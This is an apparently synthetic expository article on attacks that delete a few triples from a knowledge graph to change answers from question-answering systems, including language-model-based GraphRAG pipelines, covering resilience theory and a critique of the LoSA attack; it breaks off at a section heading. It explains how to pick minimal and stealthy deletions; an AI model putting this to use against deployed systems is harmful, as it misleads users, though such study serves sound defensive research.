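# Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge-Graph Question Answering by Deleting a Few Triples

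## How knowledge graphs answer questions and what the attacker can do

A knowledge graph stores facts as *triples*, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A large graph holds billions of triples. Knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA) is the task of using such a graph to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Virtual assistants and biomedical search engines use it. Each answer depends on particular triples, often only one or two, so an attacker who deletes them can make the system give a wrong answer or no answer.

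The usual format for triples is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* defines a graph as a set of triples. Subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and each triple is an arrow from its subject to its object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* gives the examples (Bob, is interested in, the Mona Lisa) and (the Mona Lisa, was created by, Leonardo da Vinci). These triples share a node, so a program can follow both arrows to find who painted the picture Bob is interested in. Each arrow followed is a *hop*. This question takes two hops, while finding the capital of France takes one.

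Most research on KGQA uses one of three public graphs. Volunteers have directly edited Wikidata, which is hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, since 2012. DBpedia, which dates from 2007, uses software to extract facts from Wikipedia articles. Freebase was a community database that Google took over and then shut down in 2016, though researchers still run tests on old copies. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma et al., 2025), a paper on a deletion attack, puts DBpedia at about 1.3 billion triples and Wikidata at about 15 billion.

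### From question to query to answer

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" A KGQA system first has to match the words to the graph. In Wikidata, France has the identifier Q142 and the relation "capital" has the identifier P36. The system then writes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of triples:

```
SELECT ?capital WHERE { wd:Q142 wdt:P36 ?capital . }
```

The part in braces is a triple whose object is left blank. The database searches for every triple that fits, finds one, and returns its object, Paris.

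SPARQL has a companion language for changing data. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Update* (2026), a working draft of its next version, includes a command that removes any triples the user lists, provided the store contains them. Paris is Q90 in Wikidata, so the attack on this question is one line long:

```
DELETE DATA { wd:Q142 wdt:P36 wd:Q90 . }
```

The system still parses the question correctly and writes the same query, which runs without an error. But no triple fits the pattern any more, so the result is an empty list rather than another city such as Lyon or Marseille. A query this simple is *monotone*, meaning that deleting facts can remove answers but never add new ones.

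In Wikidata, the kind of failure a deletion causes can depend on where the deletion happens. Wikidata's editors write statements, each with a rank (preferred, normal or deprecated), and software turns the statements into triples. As Malyshev, Krötzsch and colleagues (2018) explain in *Getting the Most out of Wikidata*, the short "wdt" triples in the query above exist only for the highest-ranked statements about a given subject and relation. Wikimedia's technical documentation page *RDF binding* describes the same rule for its reduced export, which includes only the preferred statements where both preferred and normal ones exist. Suppose France's page listed Paris as preferred and Versailles, a former seat of the court, as normal. If someone deleted the Paris statement on Wikidata, the software would generate a new short triple for Versailles, and the query would return a wrong answer. If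 someone instead deleted the Paris triple from a private copy of the exported data, no triple for Versailles would replace it, and the query would return nothing.

### Four ways of using the graph

Not every KGQA system runs a query, and the differences determine when a deletion starts to matter.

MST5, the system that Pokharel and colleagues attacked, is one of the systems that run a query. It uses a trained translation model to turn questions in several languages into SPARQL. Deleting a triple from the store takes effect at once, because the next query runs on the changed store. How soon an edit to Wikidata reaches the store depends on how the store is updated. Malyshev and colleagues reported in 2018 that Wikimedia's public query service typically picked up edits in less than 60 seconds, while downloadable copies came out weekly. Pokharel and colleagues used a Wikidata copy from November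 2020 and a DBpedia copy from October 2016, so later edits to the public graphs could not have affected their data.

A second group of systems reasons over a small piece of the graph with a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the arrows between nodes. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, divide one such system, GNN-RAG, into four stages:

1. Entity linking finds the nodes that the question mentions.
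2. Subgraph retrieval collects the triples around those nodes. It uses personalised PageRank, which favours nodes that a random walk from the starting points visits often. The result is the *retrieved subgraph*.
3. The graph neural network scores the nodes in the retrieved subgraph as possible answers.
4. A language model writes out the answer.

Here a deletion takes effect the next time the system retrieves triples, without retraining the network. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained three models of this type once on complete evidence, then used the same weights after removing triples.

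Such a system can miss the answer even when the retrieved subgraph contains it. Kumar and Mishra reworded multi-hop questions over Freebase so that the order of the hops no longer matched the original, but they changed no triples. The retrieved subgraph still contained the correct answer in 74% of cases, yet accuracy fell from 52.9% to 0.68%. Accuracy recovered almost completely when they gave the network the original subgraph with the reworded question, so the retrieved triples caused the drop, not the network. An attacker might get a similar effect by deleting triples on the path to an answer while leaving the answer itself in place, although this experiment did not test that.

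Other systems give the evidence to a language model as text. Wang and colleagues wrote the triples into the prompt and gave the model no other graph evidence. In graph-based retrieval-augmented generation, or GraphRAG, the graph itself comes from documents. In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a version in which a language model extracts triples from each passage. To answer a question, the system retrieves ten passages, follows their triples to related passages, and gives at most ten passages to the model that answers. A deletion again takes effect at the next retrieval, by changing which passages the model reads. It may not change the answer, since a language model may well have learned a fact such as the capital of France in training. If the operator rebuilds the graph from unaltered documents, the triple is likely to come back.

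Embedding systems are the slowest to reflect a deletion. A *knowledge graph embedding* is a trained model that represents every entity and relation as a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the vectors to score how plausible a triple is. To find the capital of France, the system scores (France, capital, X) for each candidate X and picks the highest. The vectors already encode the graph's facts from training, so a deletion has no effect until someone retrains the model. Even then, deleting the target fact may not be enough, because the model can infer it from related facts, so attackers look for related facts to delete. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses a language model to choose the triple to delete, and its prompt includes a worked example from a graph of English words. In the example, the target is (telephone, verb group, call), and the triple to delete is (call, verb group, telephone), the same link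 in reverse.

### Reading the graph and changing it

An attacker who can read the graph can find the triples an answer depends on by writing a plausible query for the target question, running it, and looking at the triples that match. This is easy with a public graph. The attacker doesn't need to know how the target system works inside.

To delete those triples, an attacker needs write access to the public graph, the system's copy of it, or the text it is extracted from. Wikidata, a public graph, accepts edits even from people without an account, though other editors can undo them. Changing the system's copy normally requires being an insider or breaking into the operator's servers. To remove a fact from DBpedia, which is extracted from Wikipedia, an attacker would change the Wikipedia article and wait for the next extraction.

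W3C's update standard treats querying and updating separately. A service that answers queries doesn't have to accept changes, and a store can keep and modify its own copy of someone else's graph. So being able to query Wikidata doesn't let an attacker change a company's copy of it, and deleting triples from one's own copy harms nobody else.

Papers on these attacks often blur the difference between access to the model and access to the graph. Pokharel and colleagues call their attack "black-box" and say that it requires only query access to the question-answering system. The attacker never sees the model's internals, but does need write access to the graph, because the method deletes triples through the database's update service. They consider the scenario plausible because DBpedia and Wikidata are open, but this mostly means that anyone can read them. Openness helps an attacker delete triples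 from Wikidata, but much less from DBpedia, which has no page where a visitor can remove one.

Tang and colleagues are more explicit and define three levels of attacker, of which only the most powerful can inspect and edit triples. They describe this attacker as an insider, or as someone who has compromised the component that processes the graph. The attacker can alter the evidence collected for one question but does not control the documents or the full graph. Kumar and Mishra call the power to write to a graph or its source documents "a strong and often unrealistic capability", and the attacker in their study can only submit questions. They are probably right about private stores, but the claim is harder to defend for a graph that the public is invited to edit.

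An attacker who can only delete triples is also weaker than one who can add them. In *RAG Safety* (2025), the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance and inserts triples that form a chain of relations from the question to that answer. In the running example, this attacker could add (France, capital, Lyon). An attacker who can only delete can't choose the answer this way, because the system falls back on whatever is left after the evidence is removed.

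### How large an attack is

The *attack budget* is the most triples an attacker may delete. Researchers state it in three ways.

The simplest budget is a count, *k*, of the triples the attacker may delete. Pokharel and colleagues tried values of *k* from 3 to 11 for each question, although they also call the budget a percentage when describing the attacker.

A budget can also be a share of the evidence for one question. Wang and colleagues remove a share *α* of the *n* evidence triples, rounding *αn* to the nearest whole number, but they always remove at least one triple and leave at least one. Tang and colleagues remove 5% of the triples in the question's evidence graph and round down. At a share of 5%, a question with 15 evidence triples would lose one triple under Wang and colleagues' rule and none under Tang and colleagues' rule.

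Finally, a budget can be a share of the whole graph. This suits an attacker who wants to make a trained model worse overall rather than on a particular question. One percent of DBpedia, for example, is about 13 million triples.

These figures cannot be converted into one another without more information. For example, seven triples are about five billionths of DBpedia, but 70% of the evidence for a question whose evidence consists of ten triples. The same deletion can therefore look tiny or enormous, depending on which figure is reported.

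Triple counts are also not always comparable across graphs, because graphs differ in how many triples they use for one fact. Malyshev and colleagues show that Wikidata's export encodes a single statement more than once, as a short triple and again through an extra node that carries the rank, the references and any qualifications. Deleting the short triple for Paris would make the query above fail, but a query written to go through the extra node would still find Paris.

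The attack also depends on the *candidate subgraph*, the part of the graph from which the attacker picks triples to delete. It may or may not be the same as the retrieved subgraph. Deleting three of the triples that touch the answer is a very different attack from deleting three triples anywhere in the evidence. A small candidate subgraph may contain fewer triples than the budget allows the attacker to delete. When this happens in their experiments, Wang and colleagues delete every candidate, so the stated share is an upper limit on how much they delete.

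### What counts as success

*Strict success* means that the attacked system returns a non-empty answer that differs from the original. *Loose success* also includes cases in which it returns nothing. Deleting (France, capital, Paris) from a private copy leaves the system with no answer, so it counts only as a loose success. Using the loose definition can more than double an attack's reported success rate, as it did when Pokharel and colleagues tested theirs on DBpedia. Users can see that an answer is missing but may have no reason to doubt a wrong one.

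Many studies report a fall in F1 instead of a success rate. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of returned answers that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of correct answers that the system returned:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a question has three correct answers and a deletion leaves the system with only one of them. Precision stays at 1, recall falls to 1/3, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.5. Either definition of success would count this partial loss only as a changed answer. An empty answer and a completely wrong one both have an F1 of 0, so the score doesn't show which one the system gave. A drop of ten points in average F1 could mean that one question in ten failed completely or that every question got slightly worse.

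Papers define F1 differently. Wang and colleagues compute it over sets of answers, and in their main results a name must match exactly, while Tang and colleagues compute it over the words in the answer. If the correct answer is "Adeline Virginia Woolf" and the system returns "Virginia Woolf", counting words gives an F1 of 0.8 and exact matching gives 0.

Each of these measures needs a point of comparison, because removing evidence does some damage however it is chosen. The usual one is a *random-deletion baseline*, which measures the damage from deleting the same number of triples at random. The baseline is informative only if the random triples come from a sensible pool. Suppose a question has ten triples of evidence and its answer depends on one of them. Three random deletions from those ten will include the crucial triple 30% of the time, while an attacker who can identify it will delete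 it every time. Three random deletions from all of DBpedia would include it about once in 430 million attempts, so almost any attack would look effective by comparison. Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both draw their random deletions from the evidence for the question, which is the harder test.

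## What database theory proves about deleting facts

Database researchers studied which facts to delete long before anyone attacked question-answering systems. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, trace the problem back to 1982. It first arose for views, which are tables that a query defines. Removing a row from a view requires choosing which facts to delete from the underlying database. An attacker who wants to remove an answer faces the same choice. The results apply most directly to systems that run a query, because the theory describes how the answers to a fixed query change as facts are deleted.

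### Why many queries can only lose answers

Write *G* for the graph, *T* for the set of deleted triples, and *Q*(*G*) for the set of answers that the query *Q* returns on *G*. If *Q* is monotone, then

*Q*(*G* ∖ *T*) ⊆ *Q*(*G*)

where *G* ∖ *T* is the graph without the deleted triples. In words, every answer that the query returns after the deletion is one that it also returned before.

The proof is short when the query is a list of triples with blanks. The query returns an answer if some way of filling the blanks turns every item on the list into a triple in the graph. These triples form a *match* for that answer. If the query returns Paris after the deletion, Paris has a match among the surviving triples. Those triples were also in the graph before the deletion, so the query already returned Paris then.

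The argument also covers queries that accept alternative patterns, follow a chain of relations of any length, or compare values within a match (for example, keeping only rivers longer than 500 km). No answer to these queries depends on a triple being absent.

Deleting facts can remove answers to a monotone query but can't add new ones. If the query has only one answer, the attacker can remove it but can't replace it, so strict success is impossible. If the query has several answers, the attacker can remove some but not all of them, which counts as a strict success even though every remaining answer was there before.

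The Versailles example above doesn't contradict the theorem, because the software adds a triple after the deletion. The new set of short triples is therefore not a subset of the old one.

### Queries that can gain answers

Superlative questions are the simplest exception. Suppose a graph stores the lengths of three rivers: 1,000, 900 and 800 km. A system could find the longest with this query:

```
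SELECT ?river WHERE { ?river :length ?km . }
ORDER BY DESC(?km) LIMIT 1
```

The part in braces is monotone, but the last line is not, because it sorts the matches and keeps only the first. If the attacker deletes the length of the 1,000 km river, the query returns the 900 km river, so a single deletion achieves a strict success. Deleting the top two lengths makes the 800 km river the answer. Deleting all three leaves no answer, so an attacker who uses a full three-triple budget does worse on the strict measure than one who stops after one or two deletions.

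The attacker can also choose which wrong answer comes out, but only from the rivers already in the graph. For example, deleting the lengths of the nine longest rivers makes the tenth-longest rank first.

SPARQL has several other features that make an answer depend on a missing triple. W3C's SPARQL 1.1 standard illustrates them with small data sets, and deleting a triple or two from each one shows the effect:

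| Feature | Query and original result | Deletion | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT EXISTS | People with no recorded name: Bob | Alice's name | Alice and Bob |
| MINUS | Everyone except those with the given name Bob: Alice and Carol | Bob's given name | Alice, Bob and Carol |
| Aggregates | Total price of one organisation's books: 9 + 5 + 7 = 21 | The price of 5 | 16 |
| OPTIONAL | Names, with email addresses where known: Alice with each of two addresses, Bob with none | Both of Alice's addresses | Alice with none, Bob with none |

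*Soundness and Completeness of SPARQL Query Containment Solver SpeCS* (2022) proves that OPTIONAL, the mildest of these, amounts to a union of two queries. One returns the rows that have the extra information, and the other returns the rows that lack it. The second query lets a new row appear after a deletion. *Negation in SPARQL* (2016) shows that a single difference operator, which subtracts one set of results from another, can express both OPTIONAL and MINUS.

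The new row for Alice contains less information than the old ones, but nothing false. *Incomplete Information in RDF* (2012) calls this property *weak monotonicity*, meaning that each row after a deletion is either a row from before or a less complete version of one. It holds for every "well-designed" pattern, which roughly means that a variable introduced in an OPTIONAL part isn't reused elsewhere in the query. *On the Statistical Analysis of Practical SPARQL Queries* (2016) found that 78% of about 1.09 million weakly monotone real queries were well-designed as written.

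The protection can disappear when a query combines OPTIONAL with sorting. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language*, a working draft, places missing values before all others in ascending order. A query for the shortest river might list every river, add its length if there is one, sort by length in ascending order and keep the first row. Deleting the length of the longest river, which is 1,000 km, would move that river to the first row and make it the answer.

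The effect of an attack should therefore depend heavily on the type of question. A lookup such as "What is the capital of France?" should mostly produce empty answers, while superlatives and counts should produce wrong ones. Pokharel and colleagues broke down LoSA's results by question type, so we can compare them with this prediction.

### The smallest deletion that removes an answer

*Resilience* measures how many deletions an attack needs. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) defines it for a yes-or-no query as the smallest number of facts whose deletion changes the answer from yes to no. To apply the definition to a single answer, the paper puts that answer into the query. "Which countries does Ana work in?" becomes "Does Ana work in France?", and the resilience of the second query is the number of deletions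 needed to remove France from the answers to the first.

To remove an answer, the attacker has to break every match that supports it, and deleting any one triple in a match breaks it. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2022), in *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming*, turn this into an optimisation problem. Each triple *t* gets a variable *X*(*t*), which is 1 if the attacker deletes the triple and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

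minimise Σ *X*(*t*), with Σ *X*(*t*) ≥ 1 over the triples in each match.

Suppose Ana has three employers, each based in one French city. The query takes three hops, from Ana to an employer, then to the employer's city, and then to the city's country. The answer France has three matches, one for each employer, and each match consists of three triples.

If the employers are in Lyon, Lille and Nice, the three matches share no triple. Each deletion can break only one match, so removing France takes three deletions. If all three employers are in Lyon, every match ends with the triple (Lyon, country, France), and deleting that triple is enough.

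This is an example of a *minimum cut*, the smallest number of triples whose deletion breaks every route from Ana to France. A classic theorem shows that this number equals the largest number of routes that share no triple. France has three supporting routes in both versions of the example, but in the second, all three share a triple, so deleting it breaks them all. Counting the routes that support an answer can therefore greatly overstate how robust it is. Graphs built from documents can have similar bottlenecks at *bridge triples*, which connect evidence from different documents.

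The smallest set of deletions that removes an answer is not always close to that answer. Suppose instead that Ana has one employer with offices in Lyon, Lille and Nice. Deleting the single triple (Ana, employer, the company) removes France. An attacker restricted to *answer-adjacent triples*, those that touch the answer or lie one step from it, would need three deletions. This attacker can delete only the triples linking the company to its cities and the cities to France. A poorly chosen candidate subgraph can therefore make an answer look more robust than it is.

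As a counterpart to the candidate subgraph, theorists divide facts into *exogenous* ones, which nobody may delete, and *endogenous* ones, which may be deleted. Freire and colleagues point out that protecting a whole relation can make an easy optimisation problem hard or a hard one easy. Protecting facts never reduces the number of deletions needed, but it can make the smallest set of deletions easier to find.

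A related measure, *causal responsibility*, ranks individual triples by how many others an attacker must delete before deleting that triple removes the answer. When all of Ana's employers are in Lyon, the number is zero for (Lyon, country, France) and two for each triple linking Ana to an employer. When the employers are in different cities, it is two for every triple. In that second case, an attacker who deleted one triple at a time, restoring each before trying the next, would see no effect, even though three well-chosen deletions remove the answer.

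### When the smallest deletion is hard to find

For some queries, a computer can find the smallest deletion in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's size. For others, deciding whether *k* deletions are enough is *NP-complete*. No one has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would provide such a method for all of them.

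The theory is most complete for *conjunctive queries* that use each relation only once. A conjunctive query requires every triple pattern on a list to match. Freire and colleagues proved that finding the fewest deletions that break such a query is either computationally easy or hard, depending on whether the query contains a *triad*. A triad is a set of three patterns in which each pair is connected through variables that don't appear in the third.

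The question "Is anyone a citizen of the country where they were born?" has a triad. Its three patterns link a person to a birthplace, the birthplace to a country, and the person to that same country by citizenship. They form a triangle in which each pair of patterns shares a variable that the third lacks. For this question, finding the fewest deletions that make the answer "no" across a whole graph is NP-complete. The employer question has no triad because its patterns form a line, and for lines the problem reduces to a minimum cut.

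Making a question longer can make the problem easier. Suppose the question is restricted to nurses, which adds a pattern for the person's profession. Deleting a person's profession triple breaks every match that involves that person, so it is always at least as good as deleting their birthplace or citizenship triple. The attacker can therefore ignore those two kinds of triple, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

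This shortcut depends on every fact taking the same effort to delete. Makhija and Gatterbauer also studied databases that can hold several copies of a fact, all of which must be deleted to remove it. There, the version with the extra pattern is NP-complete again. Something similar would apply if an attacker found some triples harder to delete than others, for instance because certain pages are closely watched.

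#### Why reusing a relation makes it harder

Knowledge-graph questions often use the same relation twice, as in "Did any Nobel laureate teach another Nobel laureate?" A "yes" requires one prize triple for the teacher, one for the student, and a triple connecting the two people. To make the answer "no", the attacker must break every teacher–student pair. Deleting a prize triple is always at least as good as deleting a connecting triple, which breaks only one pair. The attacker therefore needs to find the smallest set of laureates that includes at least one member of every pair. This is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-complete.

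*New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this query is hard, and that a query with only two patterns can be hard too. An example is "Does anyone have a grandchild?", which follows the relation "child" twice. The triple (Bea, child, Carl) can be the second hop of a match that starts with Bea's mother and the first hop of a match that ends with Carl's son. A simple flow network would contain this triple in two places, although the attacker needs to delete it only once. If the two hops used different relations, the problem would be easy.

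*Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves hardness for a fixed program in Datalog, a rule-based query language, using a similar construction in which the connecting facts cannot be deleted. The classification of queries that reuse relations is still incomplete. According to *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026), the known classification covers queries whose relations have at most two arguments, with at most one relation appearing twice and the rest appearing once.

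Most KGQA questions name an entity, and this often removes the difficulty. Suppose the attacker wants to remove Carl from the answers to "Who are Ana's grandchildren?" Each match goes from Ana to one of her children and from that child to Carl. Barring odd data such as someone listed as their own child, no two matches share a triple, so the attacker must delete one triple for each of Ana's children recorded as Carl's parent. With longer chains, the same triple can again fill two positions.

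#### Paths and graphs with one relation

Some queries check whether the graph contains any path whose relations, read in order, fit a given rule, which may allow paths of different lengths or alternative sequences of relations. Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2024) study these queries in *Resilience for Regular Path Queries*. They write relations as letters, so *ab* is a path that follows relation *a* and then *b*, and *ax\*b* allows any number of *x* steps in between.

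The problem is easy for rules called *local*. Such a rule specifies only which relations may come first, which may come last, and which may directly follow which. An algorithm builds a flow network from the graph and the rule, then finds a minimum cut. For a fixed rule, this takes time nearly proportional to the size of the graph. The rule *ax\*b* is local, and when facts can have different deletion weights, it is equivalent to the minimum-cut problem itself, with *a* marking the sources and *b* the exits.

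Finding the fewest facts to delete is NP-hard for the rule *axb|cxd*, which accepts *a*, *x*, *b* or *c*, *x*, *d*. A simple flow network doesn't track which relation came before *x*, so it would also cut the harmless route *a*, *x*, *d*. Amarilli and colleagues also show that the problem is hard for any finite list of allowed sequences if, after redundant sequences are removed, one of the remaining sequences repeats a relation.

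Longer paths can therefore be easier to break than short ones. Breaking every path of exactly two *a* steps is hard, but breaking every *ax\*b* path is easy, even though *x* can repeat without limit. When any number of steps is allowed, it doesn't matter which position a triple fills, so the attacker only has to separate the starting points from the end points. Several rules, including *ab\*c|ba*, have not been classified as easy or hard.

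Another line of work treats resilience as a *valued constraint satisfaction problem*, a general type of optimisation problem in which values are chosen for variables to minimise a sum of functions. *The Complexity of Resilience Problems via Valued Constraint Satisfaction* (2023) established the connection for databases in which facts can have multiple copies. In *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries*, Bodirsky and Semanišinová (2026) used it to prove that when a database has just one relation, with two arguments, the resilience problem for every union of conjunctive queries is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. The result holds however many times a query uses that relation. But knowledge graphs have many relations, and whether the same split holds for all conjunctive queries is still open.

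### What hardness means for a real attack

NP-completeness describes how the work can grow in the worst case as the database gets larger. It doesn't mean that any particular question is hard to attack, and an attack on a single answer usually involves few matches.

Suppose the matches for an answer contain 20 triples in total and the attacker can delete three. The attacker has only 1,140 sets of three to try. A better method starts with any unbroken match, since at least one of its triples must be deleted. The attacker tries deleting each in turn and repeats the process on the matches that remain. If each match has three triples, three deletions give at most 3³ = 27 sequences of choices. Eleven deletions, the most that Pokharel and colleagues used, give at most 177,147. Once a computer has found the matches, it can check these sequences quickly, however large the rest of the graph is.

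Larger problems are often manageable too. Makhija and Gatterbauer used a standard commercial solver for their optimisation problem. For one NP-complete query, solving time rose steeply as the data grew. But another NP-complete query, which they tested on a business-data benchmark for the related responsibility problem, was solvable in polynomial time because of regularities in the data. For more complicated queries, they struggled even to create random data that slowed the solver exponentially.

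An attacker can also accept a set slightly larger than necessary. Makhija and Gatterbauer's simplest approximation lets each *X*(*t*) take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then deletes every triple whose value is at least 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of patterns in the query. Each match has at most *m* triples and their values add up to at least 1, so at least one triple in every match has a value of at least 1/*m* and is deleted. The resulting set is at most *m* times as large as necessary. On the hard query, their approximations were between 1.1 and 1.6 times the optimum in the worst cases they tested.

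An operator can't count on computational hardness for protection. An easy computation also doesn't mean that the attack needs few deletions. If an answer has 5,000 routes that share no triple, the minimum cut is easy to compute, but the attacker still has to delete 5,000 triples. For robustness, the resilience number matters more than how long it takes to compute.

Creating a particular wrong answer is a different problem from removing an answer, because the attacker needs only one match for the query instead of having to break every match that produces the answer. In *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs*, Comer and Tannen (2026) study the smallest set of insertions and deletions that makes a chosen answer appear. They show that a computer can find this set in polynomial time for any fixed query in a class that allows recursion and can require individual stored facts to be absent.

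This result doesn't fully cover NOT EXISTS, which can contain a whole pattern. For example, a query can define the longest river as one for which there is no longer river. To make the 800 km river the answer, the attacker has to break every match for "a longer river", which again means deleting two lengths. In such cases, creating one answer requires removing every match for another pattern, so the problem can again be as hard as resilience.

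### Removing one answer and leaving the others alone

An attacker who wants to avoid detection may care more about side effects than about the number of deletions. Researchers call the general task *deletion propagation* and distinguish two goals. Minimising *source side effects* means deleting as few facts as possible. Minimising *view side effects* means losing as few other answers as possible:

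minimise |*Q*(*G*)| − |*Q*(*G* ∖ *T*)|, provided that the target answer is gone.

For monotone queries, as Makhija and Gatterbauer note, the only possible side effects on a query's results are lost answers.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose again that Ana's three employers are all in Lyon. An attacker could delete only (Lyon, country, France), but that would also remove France from the answers for everyone else who works in Lyon. Deleting the three triples that link Ana to her employers would leave everyone else's answers unchanged. The larger attack is therefore harder to notice for this question, although anyone who asked who employs Ana would notice that the answer was missing.

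Finding the attack that removes the fewest other answers can also be harder than finding the one with the fewest deletions. Freire and colleagues describe a query with three patterns in a line, much like the employer question but asked about everyone at once. One deletion removes the target answer along with another, while two other deletions remove only the target. Minimising the number of deletions takes polynomial time for this query, but minimising the number of other answers lost is NP-complete.

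Makhija and Gatterbauer's 2024 paper combines these goals in one framework. The user can specify which answers must be removed, which must stay, and which should be preserved as far as possible, and the answers can come from several queries. Their example is an airline that wants to cut costs while keeping its most popular connections. An attacker could use the same method to remove one answer while preserving the results of every query the operator is known to test. In one experiment, a better formulation of the problem reduced the solving time from over three hours to under 20 seconds.

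This covers only one aspect of stealth, changes in the answers to queries that the attacker has listed, so it doesn't account for an editor noticing the deletion in a page's history. The framework also assumes monotone queries. Deleting a river's length could make a new river the answer to a superlative question elsewhere, and the count of lost answers wouldn't include that new answer.

### What the theory leaves out

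The theorems assume that the query stays the same before and after the deletion. In a KGQA system, software writes the query and may misread the question. If it uses the birthplace relation when the user asked about residence, an attacker who plans around the correct query would delete the residence triple, which has no effect on the answer. The system's original answer may also have been wrong, in which case removing it does the user no harm.

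Deleting a triple may even change the query. A system that matches the words of a question to names stored in the graph could pick a different entity if the deletion removes a name. It would then run a different query on the new graph, and the new answers might not be among the old ones. The same can happen in a system that tries a second query when the first returns nothing. Even if each query is monotone, the system as a whole is not, because a deletion that leaves the first query without answers triggers the second.

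Learned models have no fixed query. Removing a triple can raise one candidate answer's score relative to another's in a graph neural network. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate works like the superlative query above, so a deletion can produce a new answer even when the question is a simple lookup. Retraining a knowledge graph embedding after a deletion can change the scores of many facts at once. Resilience can still measure how much evidence the graph contains for an answer, but only experiments can determine how many deletions change these models' answers.

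## The LoSA attack on a system that runs SPARQL queries

LoSA, short for "localized structural attack", targets KGQA systems that answer questions by running SPARQL queries. Pokharel and colleagues, who published it in November 2025, believe it is the first attack on such systems. It deletes up to *k* triples around the answer to one question and then checks whether the answer has changed. At its most effective, it made the target system give a different, non-empty answer to about a third of the questions on DBpedia and about one in nine on Wikidata. For many other questions, the system no longer returned any answer.

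### How the attack chooses triples

LoSA handles one question at a time, in six steps:

1. Translate the question into a SPARQL query.
2. Run the query to find the answer entity.
3. Collect every triple that touches the answer entity and uses a relation named in the query. These triples form the candidate subgraph.
4. If there are too many candidates (the suggested limit is 200), keep a random sample.
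5. Delete the first *k* triples on the list, or all of them if there are fewer than *k*.
6. Ask the question again and compare the two answers.

Pokharel and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who is the daughter of the person who discovered Radium?" The query finds the discoverer, Marie Curie, and then follows the relation "child" to Irène Joliot-Curie. LoSA therefore collects the triples that include Irène and have "discoverer" or "child" as their relation. A complete graph would contain four such triples, one from each of her parents to her and one from her to each of her two children.

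If the graph lists Marie Curie as the only discoverer, the answer depends on only one of these four triples, (Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie). With a budget of three, LoSA deletes three of the four. If they are listed in random order, it has a one in four chance of missing the triple that matters. LoSA never deletes the triple linking Marie Curie to radium, because that triple doesn't contain Irène, although deleting it would also break the query.

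Deleting the whole candidate subgraph always removes the answer if the query is a list of triple patterns with named relations, as most queries are. Every match for an answer contains at least one triple that touches the answer. That triple's relation appears in the query, so the triple is a candidate, and deleting all the candidates breaks every match. LoSA can therefore fail on such a query only if there are more candidates than it deletes.

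This happens easily when the answer is a well-connected entity. For the question "Which country is Lyon in?", the candidates are all the triples that link French towns, rivers and companies to France by the relation "country". If there are 100,000 of them, eleven deletions have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of including the triple for Lyon. An attacker who looked at the match would need only one deletion. In one passage, Pokharel and colleagues describe the candidates as the triples that the query itself selects, which would solve this problem. But their algorithm uses the wider neighbourhood of the answer, so LoSA's results probably understate how easily an attacker could remove an answer.

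LoSA also doesn't rank the candidates. It takes them in whatever order they come, so any advantage over random deletion comes from how it restricts the pool. Pokharel and colleagues didn't run a random-deletion baseline. Drawing random triples from the candidate subgraph would be almost the same attack as LoSA, so a more useful baseline would draw from all the triples that contain the answer. The difference between LoSA and this baseline would show how much the attack gains from using the relations in the query.

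### The target system

The target, MST5, comes from the same research group at Paderborn University. Srivastava, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MST5*, describe how it turns a question into a query. They started with mT5, a language model that Google had trained on text in 101 languages, and trained it further on pairs of questions and SPARQL queries. For each new question, the model receives:

- the question itself
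- the part of speech of each word
- the grammatical role of each word
- the depth of each word in the sentence's grammatical structure
- the identifiers of any entities that the question mentions.

For "Who are the grandchildren of Bruce Lee?", the last item is Q16397, Wikidata's identifier for Bruce Lee. The model has trouble predicting question marks and braces, so it writes a query with placeholders for them. Ordinary software then puts the symbols back and sends the query to the database.

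A deletion could change the query only if one of these inputs came from the attacked graph, and none of them seems to. The grammatical information comes from spaCy, a language-processing library. The identifiers come from a separate tool introduced in *Lingua Franca* (2023), a paper on translating questions. That tool can look up names in a knowledge graph to translate them, but MST5 skips the translation and uses only the part that recognises entities. The same question should therefore produce the same query before and after an attack, as the theorems about deletion assume.

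In MST5, changing the graph changes the query's result but not the query itself. This contradicts the claim by Pokharel and colleagues that LoSA's changes to the graph produce "systematically misleading SPARQL queries". Their pseudocode is consistent with an unchanged query, because it reruns the original query on the altered graph instead of sending the question back through MST5. The two procedures should give the same result for MST5, but they might not for a system that consults the graph while writing the query.

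It is less clear how Pokharel and colleagues ran MST5 on DBpedia. Srivastava and colleagues trained it on Wikidata queries and tested it only on Wikidata, and the later version, *MST5* (Srivastava, Ma and colleagues, 2025), did the same. DBpedia has different identifiers and relations, so a model trained to write Wikidata queries can't query it. Pokharel and colleagues say that MST5 works with both graphs but don't describe a version trained for DBpedia. They may have retrained the model or used the benchmark's own DBpedia queries. Either way, the Wikidata and DBpedia results may differ partly because of the queries rather than the graphs.

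MST5 also makes many mistakes without any attack. For English questions, the best average F1 scores that Srivastava and colleagues report are 0.42 on one benchmark and 0.53 on another. LoSA's algorithm treats whatever the query first returns as the correct answer, so changing an answer that was already wrong still counts as a success.

### From 486 questions to 208

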